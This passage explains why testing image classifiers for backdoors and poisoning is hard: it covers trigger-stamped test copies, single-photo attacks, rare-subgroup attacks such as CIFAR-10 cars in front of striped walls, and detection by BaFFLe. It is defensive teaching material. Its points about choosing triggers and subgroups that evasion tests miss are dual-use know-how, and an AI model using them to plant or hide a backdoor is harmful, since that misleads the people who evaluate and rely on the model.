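A larger test set doesn't help reveal a backdoor if none of its images contain the trigger. The team can add likely triggers, such as small squares, stickers or logos, to copies of the test images and calculate a separate confusion matrix for each trigger. If adding a yellow sticker to stop signs makes the model classify them as speed limit signs, the team has found a serious fault, whether or not anyone planted it. But the team can test only the triggers it thinks of, and an attacker can choose almost any pattern.

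An attack on one particular photo is just as hard to find, because that photo probably isn't in the test set. Vulnerability scores can show which known inputs would be easiest to attack, and voting certificates can limit how much a given number of changed examples could affect the predictions for those inputs, but neither can show that an attack has taken place.

Attacks on rare subgroups fall in between. Zhang and colleagues found only 12 cars in front of vertically striped walls in all of CIFAR-10, about two for every 1,000 cars. Even if a model classified all of them as birds, the car→bird count would barely rise. BaFFLe detected this kind of attack although none of its voters had such photos, because inserting the backdoor also changed the model's errors on other images. A team can't rely on such side effects. If errors on a rare subgroup would be dangerous, the team should collect enough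 photos to test that subgroup like a class of its own.
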